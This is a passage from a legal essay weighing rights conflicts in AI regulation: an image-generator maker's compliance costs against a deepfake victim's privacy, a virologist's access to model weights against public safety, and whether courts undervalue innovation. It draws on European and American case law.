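| Person exposed to harm | Life and private life | A duty to act on known dangers, with wide choice of means | No general right to protection | None, since the claim supports limits |

Compute thresholds do not appear in the last column because they forbid nothing and seldom touch a user directly.

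### A developer's costs and a victim's privacy

Suppose a company with six employees offers an image generator. To comply with the EU's ban on AI-made intimate imagery, it needs a filter that costs a fifth of its revenue. The company invokes its freedom to conduct a business. A woman invokes her right to private life because a colleague used the generator to make a fake nude picture of her.

In Europe, the woman has a much stronger position than the company. States may restrict the company's right broadly, while under *K.U.* they must act against serious sexual abuse of a person's identity. The company could also cite *K.U.*, because the judges wanted the actual offender brought to justice and did not accept a claim against the provider as a substitute. It could argue that the police should pursue the colleague and leave its software alone. But the police usually act after the picture has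 spread, and nothing in *K.U.* stops a legislature from requiring precautions as well. The woman's right justifies the filter but does not strictly require it. If the EU repealed the ban, she would have to prove that criminal law and removal of the picture from platforms left her without effective protection.

The company's best chance would be to challenge how much the duty demands of it. "Reasonable and adequate" measures need not be the same for a company with six employees as for one with thousands, and a judge might accept a cheaper filter that fails somewhat more often. The woman could answer that the harm to her does not depend on the company's size.

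In an American court, the company's complaint about cost would fail almost automatically, but the woman would have no constitutional claim if the state did nothing. If the state passed a law, it would defend that law by citing her privacy as its own interest. The company would claim that the law restricts expression, and the court might apply strict scrutiny. Even a small burden on speech could therefore endanger the law, though a heavy financial burden could not. Her interest can still prevail, as the privacy of revenge porn victims did in *Casillas*.

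### A researcher's access and public safety

A virologist might want the weights of a biological AI model to study which mutations help a virus evade vaccines. Her results could improve vaccines, but the same predictions could help someone design a more dangerous virus. Suppose the developer is willing to share the weights, but a new law allows access only through the developer's own servers.

If the developer refused to share, she would have little ground for complaint. In *Leander*, the Strasbourg court protected access to information that others are willing to share. In *Zemel v. Rusk* (1965), where an American had been refused permission to travel to Cuba, the U.S. Supreme Court held that freedom of speech does not include an unrestrained right to gather information. She has a better claim to information that European governments hold. In *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v Hungary* (2016),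 the Strasbourg court accepted a right of access to some state-held information if the applicant needs it to inform public debate, and mentioned academic researchers among those who may deserve access. She could probably obtain the conclusions of a public authority's safety tests, though not the details that would help an attacker.

Here the law stops a developer from giving a researcher model weights it is willing to share, so in Europe it interferes with her freedom of research and her right to receive information. The state can reply that *Öneryıldız* obliges it to license and supervise dangerous activities. Protecting other people's lives would also weigh more heavily than an administrative preference. A total ban would still be hard to justify if she could safely do the work under supervision. Access through a server may be enough to test predictions, but examining how the model stores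 its knowledge requires the weights. A secure laboratory where visiting scientists can study them would meet much of her objection.

The conditions of access then become the main issue. A rule that admits only staff of large universities would exclude independent researchers, who have found flaws in many commercial systems. European judges would look for published criteria, a time limit for decisions and a right of appeal. In the United States, an excluded researcher would first have to persuade a court that model weights are speech, or at least that she needs them for her own speech. Otherwise, the government would need only a rational reason for the restriction.

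Public safety would probably outweigh a claim to unrestricted release of a model with proven dangerous abilities. In Europe, a researcher would have the better argument against a law with no exception for supervised research.

### Whether this ranking undervalues innovation

In these conflicts, claims about expression or research get stricter review than claims about business. This ranking can look arbitrary, because a company that uses AI to find new medicines may do more for the public than one whose chatbot writes horoscopes, but a law restricting the horoscopes could face stricter review.

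Neves argues that business freedom protects innovation that ultimately benefits citizens, for example in digital health. She adds that companies hold power over people, but governments also hold power over companies and can abuse it. Raffiotta argues that when several overlapping laws cover one technology, companies can no longer tell in advance what to do. In his view, this eventually weakens fundamental rights too, because those rights depend on predictable limits. He reports that 40 of 141 European "unicorns", start-ups worth more than $1 billion, have moved abroad since 2008. That figure does not show why they left, and many founders go where investors have more money.

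Defenders of the ranking reply that governments have a particular motive to silence critics. Voters can correct a bad economic rule at the next election, but only if people remain free to criticise it. The US Supreme Court suggested this reasoning in a footnote to *Carolene Products*, which proposed closer review of laws that restrict the political process. Companies can also lobby against rules that hurt them. If judges examined every costly rule as strictly as censorship, they would in effect be deciding economic policy, as American judges did in the *Lochner* era.

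The ranking does encourage companies to describe business as speech. Brown mentions firms that invoked free speech to sell data on patients' prescriptions or to avoid displaying the full price of airline tickets. Stricter review of business rules would weaken that incentive, but nearly all regulation would then face stricter review.

When assessing fair balance, a European judge can count the loss of a useful medical model as a harm to patients, whatever weight the company's own right carries. Neves' argument from the benefits to citizens therefore does not require a higher rank for companies' rights. But the patients whom a prohibited model would have helped are as hard to identify as the future victims of a model that nobody stopped. Unlike the Swiss women, these patients have no association to speak for them, so the developer may be the only party in court with a reason to mention them.
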